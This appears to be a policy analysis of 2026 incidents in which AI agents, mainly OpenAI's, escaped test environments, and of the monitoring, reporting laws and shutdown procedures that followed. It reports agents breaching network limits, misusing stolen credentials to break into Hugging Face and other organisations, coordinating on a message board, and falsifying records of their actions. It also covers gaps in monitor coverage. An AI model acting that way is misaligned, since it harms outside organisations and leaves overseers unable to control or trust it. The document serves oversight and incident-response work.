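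Thirty hours would have been enough time for OpenAI's staff to stop the tests, if they had decided to. On 19 July they took five and a half hours to begin stopping them, and even at that speed they would have finished a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But on 27 June people saw a correct alarm and decided not to stop, and a replay can't show what they would have done after another alarm.

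OpenAI has changed the rule for that decision, and responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. They would therefore need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June the staff apparently needed one to stop it. For an alarm like that one, the new rule may help more than the faster detection.

The replay is much weaker evidence than a live test because OpenAI ran it, had an interest in a good result, and used a case that its engineers had studied for weeks. OpenAI acknowledges that, for its reviews of past runs, it used hindsight to make the monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the incident. A detector tuned on one escape should be good at finding that escape, just as Google's flu model matched the seasons it had learned from, but the next escape may look different.

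The July incident was also unusually easy for a monitor in one respect, because a large share of the agents were involved. Suppose that OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and that the monitor catches 90% of the 1,200 that joined the message board and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,080 of those that joined and 188 harmless ones, so 85% of its alarms would be real. In ordinary work, where perhaps one run in 100,000 goes badly wrong, the same monitor would produce about 1,100 false alarms for every real one, so a monitor that does very well on a replay of the incident can still be unusable in ordinary work.

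Neither of OpenAI's August reports gives a false-alarm rate, and replaying a single real escape can't establish one because it contains few harmless runs to test. The rate determines whether the 30-minute rule is workable. If 1% of 20,000 harmless runs over five days set off false alarms, and each alarm paged a responder, there would be a page every 36 minutes on average. Staff would barely clear one before the next arrived, and would be under pressure to pause everything or dismiss alarms quickly. At a rate of 0.01%, they would get two pages over the five days and could investigate both thoroughly.

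OpenAI could publish the figure without revealing anything useful to an attacker or an agent. It would need to state how many runs the system watched in a month, how many alerts the system raised, and how many of those were real.

### The September escape

A better test came on 20 September 2026, when an agent in an OpenAI training run got past its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing the case 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run, and the incident contributed to a wider pause in its work.

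In July, the first alert that led OpenAI to its agents came eleven and a half days after they had reached the internet, so detection in September, on a Sunday, was about 1,100 times faster. Unlike the replay, the September escape was one nobody had prepared the system for, and the result depended on people as well as software. The 3 minutes are at least as encouraging as the 15 minutes to detection, because most of the failures before July happened after someone had noticed something.

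This is still one case, reported by the company itself. If a monitor catches the only escape it faces, its true detection rate could be anywhere above 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. Counting the replay as a second success, which is generous, raises that lower limit to 22%. No one knows how many escapes the monitoring missed in the same weeks, because a missed escape enters the record only if somebody else finds it. Outside testers have also found gaps in the monitoring's coverage.

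An agent can do a lot in eighteen minutes, though in September the agent apparently did little harm in that time. In July, the agents posted the credentials where every other agent could use them, 26 minutes after first stealing secrets from Hugging Face. An alarm 15 minutes after the first theft would have left 11 minutes to prevent the posting.

### Time to notice and time to tell

A company must first notice what its agents have done and then warn those affected outside the company. The table shows how long each step took where the dates allow it, and gives only the total time for the last two cases.

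| Case | From event to notice | From notice to telling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| July intrusion, at Hugging Face | Up to 2.4 days | About 3 days to the public | 5 days |
| July escape, at OpenAI | 11.5 days | 1 day to Hugging Face, 2 days to the public | 13 days |
| Use of Hugging Face accounts in May, at OpenAI | Apparently over 2 months | Up to 5 weeks to a partial public account | 105 days |
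| September escape, at OpenAI | 15 minutes | Within 5 days to the public | Within 5 days |
| Anthropic's models entering three organisations | – | – | 3 to 4 months from the earliest case to the public |
| Australia's Medicare portal | – | – | 84 days to the government |

OpenAI was slow to notice the July escape, but it told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection and the public a day later. Monitoring the tests could have removed nearly all of the delay. A legal duty to report within 24 hours of becoming aware would have changed almost nothing.

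The other long delays are harder to interpret. The Australian government learned about the incident involving the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after 84 days. The remedy is better detection if nobody had noticed the incident for 83 days, but a duty to report if a company had known for most of that time. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during wrongly configured tests that went back to April, and it is similarly unclear how much of that delay came before anyone noticed. Developers could clarify this by publishing when each incident happened, when they noticed it, and when they told those affected.

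Outsiders found several of the cases first. Transluce, an independent AI research organisation, found attempts by agents on US government websites, and OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had probed such sites. Researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on an abandoned German wiki and on RubyGems, a public library of software. According to Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after third parties reported them. The outsiders worked from traces that agents left in public places. Agents that left no such traces would be missing from this record, so the typical delay before detection could be longer than in the known cases.

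For the organisation under attack, only the total time from escape to warning matters. If OpenAI had noticed the escape half an hour after it happened on 8 July and taken a day to write to Hugging Face, the letter would still have arrived two days before the intrusion. After 84 days, a letter is too late to keep an intruder out, but it can help an organisation find out what it lost and change passwords that the intruder may still hold.

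## Reporting AI incidents to those who can act

OpenAI told Hugging Face, on its own initiative, about its agents' role in the July intrusion. California, where OpenAI is based, has required AI developers to report certain incidents since January 2026. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

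### What developers must report

The table compares the duties of companies that develop the most advanced models. The California column follows the signed text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
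| What triggers a report | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer by a model | Largely the same as California |
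| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Internal testing | Uncertain for models not on the EU market | Counts, except for deception in a test designed to provoke it | As in California |
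| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only through the deception trigger | As in California |
| What the authorities may do | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it, impose fines | Pass the report to other public bodies; sue large developers that fail to report, for up to $1 million per violation | Seek fines for failing to report |

The AI Act sets the EU's basic duty to report incidents, but the deadlines come from the code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily. A separate reporting duty for makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will not apply before December 2027. Illinois has also followed California, with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53.

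California's triggers are narrow. If an agent copies a model's weights to an outside server, the first trigger applies only if someone dies or is injured as a result. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Most reports under these triggers will therefore describe harm that has already happened.

The deception trigger is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack came closest to meeting this trigger, because some agents falsified records of their actions during a test of hacking rather than deception. But the falsifications were small, and a lawyer could argue they did not make a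 catastrophe more likely. The trigger is too narrow for early warning if no report is due after 700 agents join an attack on another company.

A report also needs to reach someone who can act on it. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law gives the office no power to stop a test, and nobody has to warn the organisation under attack. The EU's AI Office has more authority over developers, but withdrawing a model from the market is a slow way to stop an ongoing attack.

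### Would a wider duty have worked in July?

Suppose a developer had to report any escape from a test environment. The table shows the latest date on which OpenAI could have reported each main sign under three of the deadlines above. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

| Sign at OpenAI | 15 days (California) | 5 days (EU code) | 72 hours (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team notices forbidden internet access | 10 June | 31 May | 29 May |
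| 27 June: an alert about a network scan | 12 July | 2 July | 30 June |
| 5 July: an unauthorised administrator on a server | 20 July | 10 July | 8 July |
| 19 July: the alert that led OpenAI to its agents | 3 August | 24 July | 22 July |

Any of these rules would have required a report on the May sign long before the intrusion. A 15-day deadline for reporting the June alert would have been a day too long. By 19 July the deadline no longer mattered, because OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, sooner than any of the three rules would have required.

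The dates hold only if staff would have recognised each sign as something to report. They let the test continue on 27 June, so they might not have reported the alert. A report in May would have gone to a government office, which could have warned Hugging Face only if the report mentioned the accounts agents were using there.

The greater benefit might have been inside OpenAI. A senior person usually has to approve a report to a government, so a duty to report in May could have alerted OpenAI's leaders to the agents' message board before the server failed in July.

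California nearly required developers to report a wider range of AI incidents. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given them 72 hours to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and the later law, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier bill.

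OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wants the law to cover the monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). That would address OpenAI's longest delay, which was in noticing the escape, but better monitoring would not oblige a company to tell anyone what it found. SB 53's required annual review won't necessarily change this, because it covers how the law defines the models and developers subject to it, not how it defines an incident.

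### Seventy days to disclosure

When no law applies, companies decide for themselves when to disclose an incident. Manifold Security, which sells security for AI systems, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*

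Manifold has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious. It also counted the 70 days from the agent's first action, so the median includes any time before the company noticed and does not show how long that was.

The true median is probably higher. Manifold's count included only incidents that were public by 30 October 2026, so an incident from September could appear only if someone disclosed it within two months. Some incidents from the summer may still be disclosed, and those that nobody discloses will never be counted.

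The disclosures also left out much of what other companies would need. Only 24% of the 59 disclosures fully explained the root cause. About 7 (12%) gave the exact model and version, so a company using the same kind of agent usually couldn't tell from a disclosure whether it was running the same model.

### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

An incident report can come only after something has gone wrong. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to send warnings earlier, when someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The paper calls such abilities "dual-use" because they may also help defenders. Its plan borrows from the coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

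1. **Finder.** Partway through training a model, a developer discovers that it has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The finder could also be a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. **Coordinator.** The developer reports this to a central office, preferably in the US government. An outside finder would inform the developer too.
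3. **Triage.** The coordinator decides which reports deserve attention and sends each to the agency that leads on that type of risk. This one goes to CISA.
4. **Verification.** CISA confirms the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model.
5. **Defence.** Federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can fix them.

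In the example, a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, attacks American infrastructure and achieves very little. A one-year gap now looks optimistic. If open-weight models are four months behind the leading ones and organisations take three months to install updates, the agencies might have only a few weeks to find the flaws and get the updates written.

O'Brien and colleagues want a common triage scheme like the one CISA uses to decide how urgently to deal with a software flaw. This would require clearer definitions of dangerous abilities, since many of the experts they interviewed considered the current definitions too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much, to avoid liability, or too little, if they doubt that the law protects a particular report.

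Finders have other reasons to stay silent. A company may fear that the government will leak its trade secrets. A researcher who gets a model to output nuclear secrets might commit a crime by receiving them, and a chemist might commit one by making an illegal drug to check whether a model's instructions work. SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic risks if their job is to manage such risks, but it gives independent researchers no similar protection.

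The clearing house would be most useful against AI abilities that people might misuse. When an AI system escapes control, O'Brien and colleagues expect that the developer may be the most important defender, because it can contain the model or shut it down. The warning might then go from the developer to the coordinator and back to the developer. In July, Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal were the outsiders who most needed a warning, and they needed it within hours or days.

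### Channels that companies and governments have set up

The United States has since moved away from part of this plan. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an executive order that had required developers of the largest models to report some test results to the government. In July 2025 his administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre under the Department of Homeland Security, modelled on those in banking and other industries.

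The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Members can use this agreement to warn each other about faults that their models might have in common. Most organisations that an escaped agent might attack are not members, so somebody would still have to warn them separately.

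A more ambitious scheme appeared after the July attack. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a draft from an alliance of more than 120 organisations that includes Nvidia and Cisco. Members would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. The timetable has four steps:

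- tell affected organisations as soon as possible
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days
- publish preliminary facts within 30 days, where appropriate
- report on repairs within 90 days

SAFE fits the July case better than any of the laws. In May, OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts. Under SAFE, this would probably have counted as unauthorised access and required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face, if OpenAI had noticed. The draft also says that a belief that the target was simulated "does not remove the duty to report it". This is sensible because a break-in affects an organisation in the same way whether or not the agents believe they are in a test.

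Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares SAFE to NASA's aviation safety reporting system and describes the software that runs an agent as its flight recorder. But SAFE offers no legal protection, whereas pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A flight recorder is useful because nobody on board can alter it, but some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts.

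Governments have begun to create channels too. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. It could help if an AI agent escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, because a quick explanation might keep the attacked country from thinking the attack was deliberate. The two governments would first need to agree which events justify a message and who on each side can act on one that arrives at night.

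### Proposals for new institutions

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then let it restore them 18 days later. Anthropic disputed the government's reason, which it described as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where company and government staff with security clearances would share classified information.

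Information would flow both ways. An AI company may see suspicious questions about a pathogen without knowing whether a hostile group is working on it, while an intelligence agency may know about the group but not about its questions to a chatbot. The centre would combine what they know, test models using secret information and warn both sides in a crisis. Hersman would begin with biological risks because cybersecurity already has better channels.

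To persuade companies to take part, Hersman would limit their legal liability and bar the government from using what they share to punish them. The centre would not receive identifiable user logs and would stay separate from law enforcement. These terms make sense for reports about dangerous customers, but they would be too generous if they let a company avoid responsibility for its own careless testing. The centre would also have done little in July, because she designed it to catch people misusing AI.

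After the July attack, a federal investigator would have been more useful than the outside investigators, who depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because it could have demanded records and decided what to publish. One possible model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines accidents and recommends changes but cannot punish anyone. American law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less to fear from its conclusions. But an investigator usually arrives after the harm, so its findings can help prevent only later accidents.

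An international monitoring body would face the same difficulty as the World Health Organization, because a government that reports an incident may hurt its own companies. The OECD runs an AI incidents monitor, but it relies on news reports and so learns only of incidents that are already public. A stronger body could have the same right as WHO to follow up informal reports. Independent researchers who find traces of escaped agents could then supply those reports, as ProMED does for disease.

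Some people prefer the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that no nuclear material has gone missing. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips to detect an undeclared training run, but the count would not reveal an agent misbehaving on declared chips.

### Disputes over reporting

Supporters of voluntary reporting can point to OpenAI, which disclosed its role in the July attack a day after recognising it, although the state's law did not require a report. A voluntary scheme can also change its rules faster than a legislature can change a law. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback" against SAFE.

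Supporters of mandatory reporting have the better evidence. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, and very few companies contributed to the government's voluntary cyber-threat exchange. Companies are most likely to stay silent about their most embarrassing incidents. Even so, Wiener and state lawmakers from New York and Illinois asked AI companies in September to agree on a voluntary safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), perhaps because it could start sooner than a new law.

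The choice between broad and narrow triggers is harder because a large developer may have to review tens of thousands of events. Suppose its monitoring flags 20,000 events a month. In 200 of these an agent really exceeded its limits, and in two it reached another organisation's systems. If the developer reported every flag and each report took half an hour to read, the government would need more than 60 full-time staff for this company alone. If it reported only the 200 real cases, reading them would take 100 hours a month. If it reported only deaths and billion-dollar losses, the government might receive nothing, and nobody would have to tell the two organisations affected.

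O'Brien and colleagues warn that too many reports could overwhelm a coordinator, citing the problems of the US hotline for child sexual abuse material. But developers could have a broad duty to report without filing a full report on every incident. They could report immediately when an agent reaches someone else's system or tries to escape again after a fix, and send monthly totals for other incidents. The totals would show how often agents exceed their limits, which outsiders need to know to judge whether a developer's monitoring works.

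Companies want confidentiality because a report may reveal an unfixed weakness or invite a lawsuit. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may guess which company a summary describes, unless the state leaves out the details that would make the summary useful.

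The fear of lawsuits grew on 16 November, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. Other companies may conclude that OpenAI's detailed disclosures made it easier to sue the company. But OpenAI probably couldn't have concealed its role for long, because Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server. A law could give companies less reason to hide incidents by barring the use of their reports as evidence, while still allowing cases based on other evidence.

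Publicity also helped connect the two companies in July, when OpenAI got in touch after Hugging Face's announcement. A confidential report to a state office might not have reached anyone at OpenAI. But publicity can do harm if it comes before the victim has changed its stolen passwords, which is a good reason to warn victims first and the public a few days later.

There is less disagreement about warning victims directly, although none of the three laws in the table requires it. Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that this may often mean contacting customers before making an incident public. A developer might hesitate because it doesn't yet know whether its agents did any harm, or because it expects its lawyers to read a warning as an admission of guilt. A short message with the times, accounts and internet addresses involved would still let the recipient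 check its own logs. If checking costs $2,000 and could prevent half of a $1 million loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 0.4%. Most developers could meet that standard long before they were certain enough to announce the incident publicly.

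## Stopping an AI system after an alarm

Responses to a warning about an AI agent range from suspending one run to shutting down data centres. Small responses take effect quickly and do little damage if the alarm was false, but large ones can take days to arrange, and a mistake could harm millions of people.

### From one run to a whole network

The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared each step in advance.

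| Response | Time to take effect | Damage if the alarm was false | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one run | Seconds if automatic, up to hours if staff decide | A delayed task | One unexplained alarm |
| Revoke credentials | Minutes, or longer if another organisation issued them | Interruptions for others who use them | A sign that an agent has obtained or misused a credential |
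| Cut network access | Minutes | Idle researchers or a halted service | An attempt to reach a forbidden address |
| Pause a class of training or tests | Hours | Days or weeks of delay | A confirmed breach that similar agents could repeat |
| Withdraw a model | Hours to days | Customers lose a service | A confirmed fault that safeguards can't contain |
| Ask a cloud provider to stop service | Hours to days | An innocent customer may go offline | Times, accounts and addresses that the provider can check |
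| Restrict networks, computing or power more widely | Days, unless governments have planned for it | Harm to hospitals, payments and food supply | Near-certainty of a grave danger that smaller steps can't stop |

The cost-loss rule gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence must be. If an escape would cause $100 million of damage and a response would prevent half of it, a pause that costs $10,000 is justified when the chance that the escape is real exceeds 0.02%. The threshold rises to 2% for disconnecting a group of research computers, which costs $1 million, and to 40% for withdrawing a model, which costs $20 million. If withdrawal prevented 90% of the damage, its threshold would fall to 22%.

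A company can suspend a run on weak evidence and use the time to find out whether it needs to do more. It should avoid deleting anything, because the incident may be hard to reproduce. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem, noting that AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions.

They also warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. Stopping the agent's program may not be enough either if the credentials it obtained still work. The agent's developer can revoke only the credentials that the developer controls, so in July 2026 Hugging Face had to replace its own.

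### Who may stop the system

A responder also needs permission to act. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a hypothetical exercise in which a security team detects an intruder with stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends preparing a decision tree in advance that shows what a company can isolate without breaking a live service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

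In their 2025 report for RAND, Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalating a risk. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommended clear escalation procedures, regular exercises and containment measures that staff can apply quickly.

These procedures don't specify who outside the company may order a stop. California's Office of Emergency Services can't order one, and the US government had no agreed rules for such an order when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

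### The American guidance of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the guidance's definitions. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits on their task. A near miss creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but does not become one.

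A control incident requires an uninstructed action, meaning one that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. An agent that obeys an attacker's command hidden in a web page therefore doesn't cause a control incident, even if it does just as much damage. This distinction helps investigators, but a responder seldom knows the cause when the alarm sounds and has to stop the agent either way.

The guidance has ten practices:

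1. Build technical controls, on the assumption that agents will often find mistakes in them.
2. Prepare staff through drills, severity scores and risk assessments.
3. Monitor agents for unexpected activity.
4. Test the monitors and keep agents away from them.
5. Preserve and analyse evidence.
6. Contain and shut down unwanted activity.
7. Verify containment before restarting.
8. Coordinate with affected parties.
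9. Notify the government.
10. Share information with the public.

The sixth practice described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* is that developers should shut down affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. They should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or an agent tampers with it, and resume work only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. Letting software stop a run but requiring senior approval to restart it makes sense because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken restart.

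The guidance is voluntary and creates no new legal duty. But National Law Review expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether developers acted reasonably, and expects its definitions to influence contracts and lawsuits.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that NIST's guidance leaves out victims. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The affected organisations were not training or testing agents at the time, so the guidance doesn't address them. He also notes that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens that agents use to act on other people's systems.

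The objection is partly fair. The eighth practice does tell developers to notify organisations whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. But those organisations also need to know how to revoke the agent's access, search for anything it left behind and save their own logs.

Late notice makes all of this harder. An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the government after another 30 days, on 10 September. An organisation that keeps logs for 90 days would by then have had six days left to save its records of the intrusion.

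### Accidental and adversarial loss of control

The American guidance deals mainly with incidents that a developer can contain. Gruetzemacher plans for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly, and divides them by cause. Accidental cases arise when AI systems interact too fast for people to supervise, or when people come to depend on them too heavily. In adversarial cases, an AI system resists attempts to stop it.

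He recommends circuit-breakers for accidents. These separate the systems automatically and are easy to reset, because the trouble should end once the systems no longer affect one another. For adversaries, he recommends graduated escalation, in which people authorise increasingly severe steps. They maintain each step until they have verified that the threat is gone, because an adversary might hide copies of itself and wait for people to relax.

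| Class | Severity | Circuit-breakers for accidents | Escalation against adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures are enough, up to closing one data centre | Kill switches, limits on the speed of automated decisions | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems |
| 1 | Justifies significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power |
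| 2 | Justifies widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Coordinated shutdowns across countries | Shutdown of power and production |

A circuit-breaker should fail safe, disconnecting the system if it breaks. But Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He wants extremely reliable verification and approval at the highest political level before anyone takes such a step. He makes a possible exception for cases where people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

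The two causes may be hard to tell apart during an incident. OpenAI's July escape was far from loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense, but it had features of both causes. Hundreds of agents began to coordinate in ways nobody had planned, and some falsified records of their actions. In a Class 0 case, this uncertainty matters little because isolating the agents is a sensible response to either cause. In a more serious case, quickly resetting a circuit-breaker could release an adversary if people had mistaken its actions for an accident.

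### How OpenAI's pauses began and ended

OpenAI halted important parts of its work twice in 2026 after incidents with its agents.

| | July and August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The breach of Hugging Face, then early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | An agent's escape on 20 September |
| How soon it followed | July, after the breach became public | Staff stopped the run within about 3 hours; the wider pause was public by 25 September |
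| What it covered | Model use in research clusters that could run code or reach the internet; two weeks of training for models intended for release; the largest planned run | All training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| Cost | Significant costs and delays, with no published total | Up to 11 days of work, and the model involved |
| How it ended | In stages, as workloads met new security rules | Work resumed on 1 October without live internet access |

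The training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the stricter isolation and monitoring that OpenAI added during the first pause. In Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, accepts an effect on "the pace of our internal development".

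The September pause followed a much smaller incident but covered more. OpenAI's safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to the company's report on the escape, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The escape disproved that assumption, which put other runs that relied on it in doubt too. Outside pressure may also have contributed. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites, while lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

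OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its defences. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore led to repairs beyond the fault that had caused it, but OpenAI judged those repairs itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

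The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from 20 September, the date of the escape. OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, so most of the work may have stopped for fewer than 11 days. Even the full 11 days is a modest delay. If AI abilities double every four months, a developer that made no progress for 11 days would end up about 6% behind where it would have been. Lasting safeguards may slow a developer more than a pause does. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow the release of models, and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

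### Automatic shutdown or human confirmation

OpenAI had a person reviewing the alert within 18 minutes of the September escape, but the agent's run did not stop automatically as it was supposed to, and staff were unsure whether it should have. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard. Nearly 90% of the time between the escape and the stop came after a person had seen the alert.

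The run would have stopped about two hours earlier if this alert had counted as severe and software had enforced OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing severe alerts. The severity rating matters because OpenAI later found similar escapes that its monitoring had rated too low, according to Mediafax. In some cases, the monitoring had treated an agent's failure to get an answer as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside service.

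Speed is the main argument for automatic shutdown. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that agents' failures may unfold faster than people can react. Human judgement can also be wrong, as it was when OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June.

People who want a human to confirm an alarm before a system is stopped worry about false stops. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly stops 0.1% of them. If each of the 100 false stops wastes $100 of computing and half an hour of a reviewer's time, the developer loses $10,000 a day and needs about six reviewers. If each alarm instead halted a whole training programme at a cost of $200,000, false stops would cost $20 million a day. An attacker who learned what triggers the alarm could also set it off deliberately. A sudden stop can itself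 do damage, for example if an agent is halfway through updating a hospital's records.

These objections are weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, where real incidents are more common and few outsiders depend on the work. In July, agents that Britain's AISI was testing took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. At that rate, if a monitor caught 90% of such runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct.

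A single run should usually stop automatically and restart only with a person's approval. People still make the final decision, but the agent can't act while they investigate. Withdrawing a widely used model or shutting down a network should need human confirmation first, because a mistaken stop could cause serious harm before anyone reversed it.

Automatic shutdown still needs human backup, as the failed stop in September showed. An alert should stay open until a separate check confirms that the agent has stopped. If no confirmation arrives within a minute or two, someone on call should have the authority to cut the agent's network access.
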